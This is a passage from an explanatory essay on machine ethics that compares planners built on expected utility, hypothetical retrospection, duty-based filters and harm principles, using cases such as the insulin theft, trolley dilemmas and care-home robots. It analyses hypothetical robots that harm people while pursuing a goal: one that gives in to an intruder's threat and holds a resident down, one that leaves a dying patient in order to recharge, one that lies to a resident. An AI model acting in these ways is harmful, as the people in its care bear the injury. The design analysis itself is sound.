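The 2025 planner doesn't replace averaging with another single formula. It lets several moral theories evaluate the same plan, each in its own terms, using what Kolker and colleagues call moral considerations. A moral consideration specifies:

- the kind of value it records, such as a number or a yes-or-no verdict;
- how to judge each transition;
- how to combine these judgements with probabilities and with the value of what follows;
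- which values are better than others;
- when two values are close enough to count as equal.

A policy's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes. An absolute ban on stealing is handled differently, because a policy violates it if there is any chance that the policy leads to theft. In the Lost Insulin, stealing at once therefore has an expected utility of −5 and violates the ban, while waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and does not violate it.

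A moral theory consists of one or more considerations and a rule for when one outcome counts as an objection to another policy. The people responsible for the system, or affected by it, choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed. Hal steals if utility ranks above the ban and waits if the ban ranks higher. If the two rank equally, the planner needs another way to decide.

Before deciding, the planner removes any policy that is worse than another on one consideration and no better on the rest. It removes waiting an hour and then stealing, because this breaks the same rule as stealing at once and has a lower expected utility, which leaves two policies.

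### How the outcomes argue

The planner chooses between the remaining policies using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure Hansson proposed for moral decisions under risk. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible given what they knew at the time.

In an example from Kolker and colleagues, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company can still defend its choice, because the chance of saving lives was worth taking. If it makes the beauty product, it has to admit that it gave up that chance. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people also regret things they could not have foreseen, and Kolker and colleagues use "negative retrospection" for a flaw in the decision itself.

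The planner turns this into four steps:

1. For every history that a policy could produce, it creates an argument that the policy was right even though it led to that history.
2. It lets an argument for one policy attack an argument for another if a moral theory answers yes to two questions. Did the second policy's history turn out worse than the first's? Was the second policy also expected to do worse from the start?
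3. It blocks the attack if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that come under attack. The total is the policy's "non-acceptability", and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest total.

With utility and the ban on stealing ranked equally, the two-hour case gives:

| Policy | History | Probability | Attack from |
|---|---|---|---|
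| Wait | Hal survives both hours | 0.16 | None |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | Utility |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | Utility |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | Ban on stealing |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | Ban on stealing |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | Ban on stealing |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | Ban on stealing |

The history in which Hal steals and both live attacks the two in which he waits and dies, because it has higher utility and stealing also had the higher expected utility. Waiting therefore scores 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84. Even if Hal steals and Carla dies, no history attacks stealing on grounds of utility, because waiting had the lower expected utility. But the ban on theft attacks every history in which Hal steals, so stealing scores 1.0. The planner chooses waiting because it has the lower score, although stealing has the higher expected utility.

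These scores count each history once for every theory that objects to it. The formula that Kolker and colleagues print multiplies a history's probability by the number of attacks on it:

$$N(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h)\,\lvert X(\pi,h)\rvert$$

Here X(π, h) is the set of attacks on the argument for policy π from history h. Under this formula, stealing would score 3.0, because all three waiting histories attack each of its histories. If the designer merged the two histories in which Hal dies while waiting, the score would drop to 2.0, even though the possible outcomes would be the same. Counting once per theory avoids that problem, but the score still depends on the number of theories. A second theory that forbids entering Carla's house would raise the score of stealing from 1.0 to 2.0.

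### One theory or several

With a single utilitarian theory, hypothetical retrospection always selects the same policy as maximising expected utility. An attack on a policy requires a rival policy with a higher expected utility, so nothing can attack the policy with the highest expected utility, and its non-acceptability is 0.

Every policy with a lower expected utility than the top policy has a score above 0. The top policy's best history is at least as good as that policy's average, and the lower policy's worst history is no better than its average. The first history is therefore better than the second, and the attack succeeds. The robot on the icy path would still be indifferent between the belt and the 1% risk of a fall. Looking back from each outcome provides reasons for a choice, but it doesn't make a utilitarian agent risk-averse.

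The single-decision version behaves in the same way. Kolker and colleagues tested it on an automated library that can recommend a book to a student the night before a test. The library can tell that the book is useful only from data on what the other students borrowed. If it recommends the book, the student has a 60% chance of using it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without, so recommending it raises the overall chance from 30% to 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out that their data was used.

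| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing scores +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Others finding out also scores −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Others finding out scores −5 instead | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

The numbers are expected utilities calculated from the published probabilities, and in each case the method picks the option with the higher value. The result differs only when Kolker and colleagues add a ban on misusing data to the first case. The ban attacks every outcome of recommending the book, while utility attacks ignoring it only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the library ignores the book.

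The procedure changes the choice only by bringing in values other than expected utility. A designer who wants a cautious utilitarian agent has to build the caution into the theory. The 2025 framework allows this in principle, because a consideration doesn't have to combine outcomes by averaging. Kolker and colleagues suggest that a theory could return every possible outcome with its probability instead of one expected value, though this would exponentially increase the information to process.

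Kolker and colleagues warn that some theories are incompatible and that combining them can produce "worst of both worlds" solutions. They also let designers put utilities into classes, so that any gain in a higher class outweighs every gain in a lower one. If holidays were in a higher class than apples, an agent might give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday in Hawaii.

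### Hal and Carla over 200 minutes

Kolker and colleagues extended the insulin case to 20 ten-minute steps for their experiment. At each step without insulin, Hal dies with probability 0.6. He can wait at home or go to Carla's house, with a 0.2 chance of getting arrested and having to wait. At the house he can search for the insulin, leave money, steal the insulin or go home. A large payment has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost and a small one a 0.1 chance. Without her insulin, Carla dies with probability 0.1 at each step.

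The expanded problem has 286 combinations of state and time. In the runs without a cost limit, the planner examined 243 of them, about 85%, because it follows only actions that might belong to a good policy. Run times averaged about 44 to 59 milliseconds across all the set-ups on a 2020 laptop.

Instead of one utility for both people, the main runs used one theory that counts only Hal's welfare and another that counts only Carla's.

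| Theories | Hal's choice | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0.109 |
| Carla first | Wait | −10.211 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal first | Steal | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing | Steal | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0.237 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the large payment | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0.147 |

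Hal's value for waiting is hard to interpret because even certain death would score only −10 on the scale from the two-hour case. Kolker and colleagues don't explain the value or say whether they changed the scale for the experiment.

The difference between Hal's values for stealing and waiting makes more sense given his chance of getting the insulin. He has a 0.8 chance of avoiding arrest and a 0.4 chance of surviving each step. If he needs to survive two steps to reach the insulin, he gets it with probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. At −10 per death, that chance is worth 1.28, which is almost exactly the difference between the two values.

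The same probability fits the non-acceptability scores. The ban on stealing adds 0.128, the chance that a theft takes place. The ban on stealing without compensation adds 0.038, which is 0.128 multiplied by the 0.3 chance that the large payment is too small.

Under Kolker and colleagues' own rules, stealing's entire score of 0.109 in the first run must come from outcomes that are bad for Carla. They suggest that the score is above 0 because Hal may die even if he steals, but Hal's theory ranks stealing above waiting, so it can't support an attack on stealing in favour of waiting. The score also drops to 0 when Hal ranks first and his theory blocks Carla's objections.

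A plain sum of the two expected utilities would also favour stealing, since Hal gains 1.28 and Carla loses 1.10. This run therefore doesn't show the procedure improving on expected utility.

The two methods can lead to different choices when one person gains a little and the other loses a lot. Suppose that Hal is certain to die if he waits, and that stealing gives him a 0.1% chance of survival but Carla a 50% chance of death. Hal's theory attacks waiting in every outcome, because he dies and stealing would have given him a slightly better chance, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 1.0. Carla's theory attacks only the half of the stealing outcomes in which she dies, so stealing scores 0.5 and the planner chooses it. Non-acceptability measures how likely a regrettable outcome is, but not how much the other policy would have reduced that risk. Waiting has the higher expected utility here,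 by about 5 points.

Ranking the theories removes this kind of conflict but can produce equally extreme choices. If the theory that favours Hal ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies any risk to Carla. If the theory that favours Carla ranks first, Hal has to wait however small the risk to her. A strict ranking of harms has the same drawback.

### Moral loops and the budget

A planner that adds up moral scores may also keep doing good and never finish its work, like an investment system that donates to charity until the business is bankrupt. Kolker and colleagues call this a positive moral loop. A bounded horizon eventually ends the loop, but the system may have spent all its money by then.

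They address this with a budget, which they interpret as what the agent is willing to spend on morality before it reaches its ordinary goal. Every transition outside a goal state has a positive cost. The planner discards policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget. From the rest, it picks those with the lowest non-acceptability and breaks any tie by choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost. A time-dependent policy can stop donating before the budget runs out.

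The budget limits the average cost, so it is risk-neutral too. A policy that costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 90 with probability 0.1 averages 18 and fits a budget of 18.5, even if a cost of 90 would ruin the business.

A budget can also override the moral theories. In two further runs, the goal was for Hal to have insulin, each step cost 1, and the budget was 18.5. The planner could not have Hal stay at home for all 20 steps, because that would have cost 20. With Carla's welfare as the only moral theory, Hal still stole the insulin, although without the budget that theory would have had him wait. Kolker and colleagues describe the result as a middle ground that is best for Carla within the budget.

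Adding the absolute ban on stealing didn't change the policy, whose non-acceptability remained 0. The planner had already removed every policy that avoided theft, so no alternative remained that could support an objection to the theft. A score of 0 means only that the procedure found no objection among the policies the planner had kept. Planners that treat ethics as a constraint may instead report that no acceptable policy exists, which at least alerts a person to the problem.

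The method is also limited to small problems. A policy with two possible results at each of 20 steps can produce 2²⁰ histories, more than a million, and the planner compares histories across policies. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny. The algorithm plans to the end of the horizon in advance. They say an n-step look-ahead would help but have not developed one. They may also try sampling histories, which would reduce the computation but could miss rare disasters.

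They also simplify Hansson's procedure by looking back only from the end of each history. Hansson looks back from earlier points too, when a decision that looks acceptable at the end might be hard to defend.

### Whose attitude to risk

A designer who gives up risk neutrality has to decide whose caution the agent should follow. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* compares two models, one in which the agent is a proxy for its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk, and one in which it is an off-the-shelf tool. A summary of the paper describes most people as at least moderately risk-averse, with considerable individual differences. Under the proxy model, two residents could therefore want different decisions from the same robot even if they agreed on how bad every outcome was.

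Copying a user's attitude to risk is difficult even with only one user. According to the abstract of the Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to gambles with small and large stakes. Under expected utility theory, this inconsistency is irrational, but the theory doesn't identify which attitude should change. A robot that learned caution from the resident's everyday choices might therefore be too cautious or not cautious enough in an emergency.

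The philosopher Johanna Thoma adds a problem about scale, which she calls the "moral proxy problem" in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). As LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) explains, it can matter whether designers consider each choice separately or all the choices of many agents together. This is clearest when the agents affect each other, as self-driving cars do, since the safest way for one car to drive depends on how the others drive. But Thoma argues that the distinction can matter under risk even when the choices don't affect each other.

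For example, suppose a fall scores −80, so that going without the support belt averages −0.8, while wearing it still scores −1. A cautious resident may reasonably choose the belt. For a company with robots in 10,000 homes, the total is −10,000 with belts and about −8,000 without them. If the falls are independent, the total without belts has less than a 1% chance of being worse than −10,000. Even a cautious company could therefore program all its robots to leave the belt off.

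The company's calculation depends on the falls being independent. Robots that run the same software may all misjudge the same patch of ice on the same morning, and the total could be far worse than −10,000. The calculation also adds up harms to different people. About 100 residents would fall so that the other 9,900 could avoid some discomfort, and being able to predict the total doesn't reduce the harm to those who fall.

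## Objections from rights, justice and integrity, and designs that answer them

A more cautious attitude to risk might change the company's decision about the support belts, but it wouldn't answer the complaint that some residents are injured for the sake of other residents' comfort. Critics of utilitarianism have made this complaint in terms of both rights and justice. They also object that maximising ignores the agent's own commitments and sets no limit on what the agent can be required to do.

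### Harming one person to save others

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 simulated dilemmas for testing AI agents. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. The agent can let it run on, switch it to a side track where it will kill three people, or push a bystander in front of it, killing only the bystander. An agent that minimises deaths pushes the bystander. Someone who believes in rights will object that the agent may not use the bystander's body to stop the trolley, however many people that saves.

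A consequentialist can reply that the example leaves out most of the consequences. A real robot could rarely be sure that the push would stop the trolley, and people would avoid a robot that might push them. Once the calculation includes both factors, it will usually favour leaving the bystander alone. But this makes the push wrong only because of those factors, so it becomes right if the robot is certain of success and nobody finds out.

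The objection applies fully to machines, since the bystander dies whether a person or a robot does the pushing. The consequentialist reply is somewhat stronger for machines, because a manufacturer installs the same decision rule in thousands of robots and can hardly count on keeping their willingness to push people secret.

### Unfair distribution

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism applies reasoning suited to a single person to a whole society, and so fails to take the separateness of persons seriously. A person can sensibly accept one bad day in exchange for ten better ones because she gets the better days, but she is not compensated if they go to other people.

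Suppose a care-home robot can do the laundry at night next to Vera's bedroom. The noise would lower her utility by 6, and getting clean sheets sooner would raise the utility of each of ten other residents by 1. The formula adds utility across people in the same way as it adds it across time, so the total is +4 and the robot does the laundry at night.

The standard reply is to give extra weight to worse-off people, which Gips mentioned. If Vera's loss counts double, the total falls to −2 and the robot waits until morning. With 13 other residents, however, the total rises to +1 and the robot no longer waits. Extra weight means that it takes more benefit to others to outweigh Vera's loss, but enough small benefits still can. A defender of weighting may accept this, since few people think that one person's sleep should outweigh any benefit to any number of others. Rawls's objection would still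 apply, because Vera gets nothing in return.

This objection also applies fully to machines. It concerns the people who bear the costs, whoever makes the decision.

### Integrity

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams answered Smart with two cases. George is an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. Someone offers him a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic researcher will take it. Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain will free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself.

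Under utilitarianism, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was probably right about Jim, but he objected that utilitarianism treats both answers as obvious. It makes no special allowance for Jim being the killer, and it counts George's deepest convictions as just one more item in the total. Williams thought a person who had to abandon his commitments whenever the total changed would lose his integrity.

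A consequentialist can reply that people's lives go better when they have commitments they don't constantly reassess, so there are consequentialist reasons to have them. George may then be the kind of person who refuses, even if refusing has worse consequences on this occasion.

Much of the integrity objection doesn't carry over to machines, since a mopping robot, for example, has no convictions to betray. Reducing Suffering's guest essay on machine ethics similarly argues that when somebody else has to make the decisions, we don't reject an ethical system only because it is hard or uncomfortable to apply.

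Negative responsibility does carry over. This is Williams's term for the idea that an agent is as responsible for what it fails to prevent as for what it does. A robot built on this idea is easy to blackmail. Suppose an intruder threatens to injure two residents unless the robot holds down a third, whom he will injure instead. A robot that minimises injuries obeys. A far-sighted consequentialist might refuse, because a robot that gives in to threats invites more of them. But a bounded-horizon agent doesn't count later threats that fall beyond its horizon.

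### Unlimited demands

Utilitarianism applies at every moment of the day. Gips gave the examples of eating in a restaurant when the money could feed starving children, and going to the cinema when the ticket price could help inoculate newborns. Critics have concluded that the theory doesn't suit human psychology.

Gips pointed out that few people live as moral saints, but a robot could. A government or a wealthy philanthropist could build thousands of ethical robots and release them to help people. He wondered whether we would like the consequences, and suggested that a robot might serve better as an adviser.

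The objection that maximising utility would exhaust the agent fails for a robot, which doesn't need rest. The demands fall on its owner instead. Suppose an afternoon of the robot's help is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to a frailer neighbour. If the robot gives both people equal weight, it will spend every afternoon with the neighbour, even though the owner is still paying for it.

One consequentialist reply is satisficing, which means aiming for results that are good enough rather than best. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes a planning formalism of this kind. The agent sets a minimum standard for each of its values, and a fact is acceptable only if it meets every standard. If the standards for two values are 1 and 2, a fact that scores 1 and 3 is acceptable, but one that scores 2 and 1 is not. The agent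 acts to replace unacceptable facts with acceptable ones.

A home robot with such standards could help the neighbour until she was reasonably well cared for and then go home. But it might stop there even if it could help her further without making anyone worse off. Wyner and colleagues leave for later work how an agent should choose between actions that it could equally well carry out. The standards are also the agent's own, so a selfish agent could meet all of them without helping anybody.

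### The robot that goes to recharge

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) object to robots that maximise expected utility. Their example is a medical robot that serves up to three patients in separate rooms and uses battery power to travel between them. One patient needs resuscitating. The robot has enough power to do it but not to reach the charging station afterwards, and it is fairly certain that other patients will need resuscitating later. If the later emergencies are numerous and likely enough, leaving to recharge has a higher expected utility than resuscitating the patient.

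Baum and colleagues think at least some ethicists would say the robot should save the patient in front of it. They argue that even ethicists who disagree would probably not want anyone to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it turn round would stop trusting it. They also claim that one can construct situations in which maximising utility is plausibly wrong "for any assignment of utilities".

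That claim could mean that every assignment fails in the same situation, or that every assignment fails in some situation, possibly a different one for each. The first reading is false. Suppose each life saved is worth 1, and two later patients will each need resuscitating with probability 0.9. Recharging is then worth 1.8 and resuscitating 1. If the designer deducts 1 for walking away from a dying patient, recharging falls to 0.8 and the robot stays to resuscitate the patient.

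The claim that every assignment fails in some case is more plausible. With a deduction of L and n later patients, the robot leaves when 0.9n exceeds 1 + L.

| Deduction for walking away (L) | Later patients needed to make the robot leave |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 99 | 112 |

A critic can defeat any finite L by adding enough patients, but only if there is no limit on how many can be added. This hospital has three patients, and a robot with a bounded horizon can only count the emergencies that fit into H steps. If at most one can occur at each step, any L above H makes the robot stay. A designer who knows the limits of the robot's world can therefore find an assignment that works in it.

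To make the robot stay, the score also has to treat abandoning a patient now as worse than being unable to reach one later, a distinction that a believer in duties would draw too. If the designer instead applies the deduction to every patient who goes without help, including those whom a robot with a flat battery can't reach, each rescue is worth 1 + L. Staying is then worth 1 + L and recharging for two later patients is worth 1.8 × (1 + L), so the robot leaves however large L is.

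The argument from trust is weaker as an objection to consequentialism, because loss of trust is itself a bad consequence. Baum and colleagues accept that, on a consequentialist view, machine ethics might require only adjusting the utilities if the artificial system really were a moral agent. Such a system would take its effect on trust into account. But they argue that present systems are not moral agents of that kind and that consequentialism isn't common sense. People want guarantees in advance that certain actions are ruled out, which is a good reason to use explicit constraints even if a perfect utility function exists.

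Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) more broadly challenges the hope that building ethics into intelligent systems will ensure good outcomes for society, and identifies several inherent limitations of machine ethics as a whole. The criticism therefore applies to both constraints and maximisation, and gives no reason to prefer either.

### Rewriting duties as utilities

A defender of maximisation can try to answer these objections by giving violations of duty a bad score, which philosophers call "consequentialising". In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a moral theory is an ordering of actions and their immediate outcomes. Any complete ordering that satisfies the axioms of expected utility has a matching utility function, whether the ordering is based on happiness or on keeping promises.

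Rosen and colleagues show how this works for ranked duties. The lowest-ranked norm gets a weight of 1. Each norm above it gets the sum of all the lower weights plus 1, divided by a small number such as 0.01. For two norms the weights are 200 and 1. An option's score is the weighted average of how well it satisfies each norm, from 0 to 1. The trolley dilemma then gives:

| Option | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
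|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When personal harm is ranked first, an agent that maximises the score will flip the switch but never push anyone. For a single choice, the rewritten duty gives the result that someone who accepts that ranking would want.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a version for whole policies, called an ethical embedding. The designer combines separate rewards for the agent's own task and for ethics into one reward, so that every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for ethics. Suppose a cleaning robot loses one ethical point by breaking a rule, and can gain at most 20 cleaning points within the horizon by doing so. Each ethical point then needs a weight above 20.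 If a longer horizon raises the possible gain to 50, the designer has to raise the weight above 50.

Over several steps, though, an agent that adds up violations may lie now to avoid lying twice later, and the horizon affects whether it does. Suppose the resident's family is planning a surprise party. The robot can tell her one lie at step 1, or refuse and end up telling two lies, at steps 4 and 6, when guests telephone. Each lie scores −3 and nothing else differs. With γ = 1, the totals are:

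| Horizon | Lie now | Refuse now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 3 | −3 | 0 | Refuse |
| H = 4 or 5 | −3 | −3 | Tie |
| H = 6 | −3 | −6 | Lie |

The robot refuses at step 1 only while its horizon is too short to include both later lies. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes distant lies count for less, and at H = 6 the robot refuses if γ is below about 0.84. Lengthening the horizon, which normally brings the agent closer to what consequentialism requires, here moves it further from the duty. An ethical embedding doesn't solve the problem, because the policy with the best ethical total still includes one lie.

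If the designer counted only violations at the present step, the robot would refuse to lie at step 1. But it would still promise two residents the same hour tomorrow, because breaking one of the promises comes later and scores 0. The scores would also change as time passed, so backward induction with one fixed set of scores would no longer predict what the robot will do.

Another option is to penalise only the first violation, as Rosen and colleagues do for norms about actions. The first violation in an episode incurs a penalty equal to the norm's full weight, and later ones add nothing. Telling one lie now would then carry the same penalty as telling two later. The drawback is that an agent that has already lied has no further reason to be honest.

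Giving lying a score of −3 also raises a philosophical objection. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defines consequentialism as the view that we can say which outcomes are good without using the idea of right action, and that the value of outcomes fully explains which actions are right. The score reverses this order, since the designer chose it because lying is wrong. The result has the form of consequentialism but a different explanation of right and wrong. An engineer may not mind this if the robot behaves correctly, but the surprise party example shows that a duty rewritten as a score can also produce the wrong behaviour when choices come in a sequence.

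### Filtering plans before maximising

A side-constraint removes options before the agent compares utilities, so the agent cannot choose them, however great their benefits. Baum and colleagues propose a "deontic filter", a set of ranked moral principles that each permit some actions and rule out others. The highest-ranked applicable principle determines which actions are permitted. If several applicable principles share the highest rank, the agent may only do what all of them permit. The agent then takes the permitted action with the highest expected utility, choosing at random if there is a tie.

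For the medical robot, they suggest this filter:

- If the request has high priority, the robot must answer it.
- If the request has low priority and answering would leave too little power to return to the charging station, the robot must recharge.
- Otherwise, it may do either.

The robot then stays with the dying patient however many emergencies may follow, even though those later patients die as a result. If equally ranked principles conflict, the filter may also leave no permitted action, and Baum and colleagues don't settle what the robot should do then.

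The filter also requires the priority of each request. The robot doesn't receive this information, because patients could then call every request urgent to get quicker service. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the strict filter with an exchange of arguments, in which the strength of a reason depends on the probability of a case and the importance of the principle that applies to it.

This reintroduces trade-offs. Suppose the strength of a reason is probability multiplied by importance, with an importance of 20 for answering an emergency and 1 for saving power. If the chance of an emergency is 10%, the reason to answer has a strength of 2 and the reason to recharge has a strength of 0.9, so the robot answers. At 4%, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.96, so the robot recharges. Giving emergencies infinite importance would restore the guarantee, but then any chance of an emergency, however small,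 would outweigh saving power.

Lindner and colleagues formalise more precise limits on causing harm. Their do-no-harm principle forbids a plan with any bad consequence that the agent causes. It rules out pushing the bystander, but also flipping the switch, and doing nothing always satisfies it. A weaker principle allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. They also formalise the doctrine of double effect, which sets five conditions:

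1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends something good.
3. The agent intends nothing bad.
4. Nothing bad is a means to the goal.
5. The overall utility of the effects is positive.

To test whether an effect is a means to the goal, the program deletes it from some of the actions in the plan and checks whether the goal still comes about. In one example, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves them both. If the program deletes Bob's wish for tea, Alice still gets her tea, so his wish isn't a means to serving her.

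Under this test, a robot may divert a trolley onto a track where it kills one person, because the five people on the main track would survive even if that death were deleted from the model. Whether the test forbids pushing a man in front of the trolley depends on how the case is modelled. If the trolley stops because the man is on the track, and his death is a separate effect, the five still survive when his death is deleted, so the program doesn't classify it as a means. A modeller who wants to forbid the push has to mark the collision itself as bad.

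### Constraining the whole policy

A filter that examines one action at a time may let the robot walk into a situation where every option is bad. Svegliato and colleagues instead apply the constraint to the whole policy. Their system solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi)$$

Here V^π is how well policy π completes the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the moral principle. The paper gives two reasons for keeping ethics out of the task's reward. Small changes to a reward can change behaviour unpredictably, and a single reward forces the designer to convert moral values into units of task performance.

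They measure the value lost to the moral constraint by the "price of morality", which is the largest gap in any state between the value of the best policy and that of the best moral policy. If a robot starting in one state could earn 20 points for cleaning without the constraint and 14 with it, and no other state had a larger gap, the price of morality would be 6. When a principle rules out every policy, they call the system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider it.

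The strictness of the guarantee depends on the principle. One of their frameworks, based on divine command theory, lists forbidden states and requires a zero probability of entering any of them, so the agent cannot accept a forbidden state in exchange for any benefit. However, if "resident injured" is on the list, almost no robot that moves around a home can meet the requirement.

Another framework, for duties that can conflict, gives each neglected duty a penalty and limits the expected total. With a limit of 6 and a penalty of 3 per lie, a robot may tell two lies if that helps it to clean. The calculation discounts later penalties, so at γ = 0.9 a duty neglected at step 22 counts only about a tenth as much toward the limit as the same duty neglected now. A designer who wants a firm prohibition has to set the limit at zero.

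In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and took less time with this method than when they changed the decision model directly. This is evidence that separating the ethics from the task helps developers, whatever moral theory they choose.

Learning agents can use constraints too. *Ethics in Action* (Li, 2024) adds one to the training of agents that play text-based adventure games, so that the moral value of future states affects what they learn. The method balances avoiding immoral behaviour against performance, so the constraint is softer than a ban.

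Penalties can work better than constraints in training. Rosen and colleagues compared an agent that subtracted moral costs from its reward with two algorithms designed to keep those costs below a limit. The agent with the penalty scored highest in all 14 combinations of norms and dilemmas they list. In one dilemma involving self-sacrifice, it scored 0.996, compared with 0.849 and 0.625 for the constrained algorithms.

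An agent that acted at random scored 0.955 in the same dilemma. The score depends mostly on the highest-ranked norm, which an agent can satisfy without achieving anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well these algorithms learn a given ranking than about which design is morally safer. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a tragic dilemma, in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

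### Least harm first

In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) measure good and harm separately. The agent first finds the policies that cause the least harm, then chooses the one among them that does the most good. They designed this order to stop an agent from doing harm as a means to a greater good.

An agent might still cause harm freely and repair it afterwards. To discourage this, they give only partial credit for repairs. The harm score is the harm caused, minus the harm repaired, plus a fraction ε of the harm repaired. With ε at 0.1, their three example policies score as follows:

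| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent chooses blue, although red does the most good. Without the extra 0.1, blue and green would tie on harm.

The drawback is that the slightest extra harm outweighs any amount of good. If a painful injection counts as a harm the robot causes, and the illness it prevents does not, the robot won't give the injection. Stojanovski and colleagues also treat all values as equally important, so a rude remark could count as much as an injury. They count repairs only if the agent caused the damage itself, and leave harm that already existed to further work. Because the harm score adds up over time, the robot in the surprise-party case would still tell one lie now to avoid two later.

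### Stored rules

A robot can follow stored rules instead of adding up utilities. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) suggests basing the rules on Immanuel Kant's ethics. The machine would take the principle behind a proposed action, test it for consistency, and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Other rules could supplement the test. In Gips's example of Kant's idea, making a promise you intend to break fails because nobody would believe promises if everyone did it.

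Gips thought a list of rules looked more practical, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten, which include "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". If the robot follows the rule against deceiving, it refuses to lie at the first step of the surprise-party case, whatever its horizon.

Rules can conflict, though. Gips asked what a robot should do if it realises that keeping a promise might cause someone pain. One answer is to treat each rule as a duty that holds other things being equal, but the robot then needs a way to decide when they are not equal. Gert allows a violation if an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing it. Gips found this reasonable but hard to program.

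A robot that follows rules still has to make predictions. It can check whether a sentence is false without looking far ahead, but to obey "Don't cause pain" it has to predict the effects of its actions up to some horizon. Until somebody proposes an exception to the rules, the robot behaves the same whether they are shortcuts for utilitarian calculations or binding in themselves.

### Five principles and a fire

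*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, by Limarga, Song and colleagues, compares five principles on one case. A fire starts on the top floor of a building full of employees. A robot can evacuate them, extinguish the fire or call the fire department, in any order. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the longer the fire burns, the more it damages the building.

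The principles judge a plan by its final state:

- **Utilitarianism** permits the plans with the best final state.
- **Hedonism**, as they use the word, permits any plan that leaves things better than at the start.
- **No new harm** forbids harms that didn't exist at the start.
- **Remove harm** requires the robot to end harms that did exist.
- **Harm avoidance** requires both.

The three harm principles excuse a harm only if every available plan leads to it.

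If the robot considers only the employees' safety, utilitarianism permits the five plans that begin with evacuation. Hedonism permits none, because nobody was hurt at the start and no plan can improve on that. If the score combines safety with a reward for putting out the fire, utilitarianism permits plans that evacuate and extinguish, in either order. Limarga and colleagues note that it is hard to say how much building damage is as bad as an injury, so they also try ranking safety first. This leaves two plans: evacuate and then extinguish, with or without a call afterwards.

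The harm principles avoid setting a price. Their results depend on which harms count:

| What counts as harm | No new harm | Remove harm | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury only | Evacuate first | All plans | Evacuate first |
| Fire damage only | All plans | Extinguish first | Extinguish first |
| Both equally | Evacuate first | Extinguish first | No plan |

The robot can avoid injuries by starting with evacuation, or avoid fire damage by starting with the extinguisher. Under harm avoidance, each harm counts as avoidable because some plan avoids it, so neither is excused, even though no single plan avoids both.

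If the extinguisher were broken, every remaining plan would involve fire damage, so the principle would allow that damage and permit the plans that begin with evacuation. Oddly, the robot would then have a usable instruction, which it lacks when the extinguisher works. A designer who uses harm avoidance needs a fallback for this situation, such as ranking the harms or asking a person, though there may be no time to ask in a burning building.

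Limarga and colleagues then check the principles against 15 formal properties, some from ethics and some from social choice theory, which studies rules for collective decisions.

| Property | Meaning | Principles that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans with the same final state get the same verdict | All five |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
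| Aggregationism | If a plan is permissible, so is every plan that is at least as good | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Independence | Changing the alternatives never makes a permissible plan impermissible | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | A permissible plan improves on the starting state | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Only what the plan newly brings about matters | No new harm |
| Negative responsibility | Only what the plan leaves in place matters | Remove harm |
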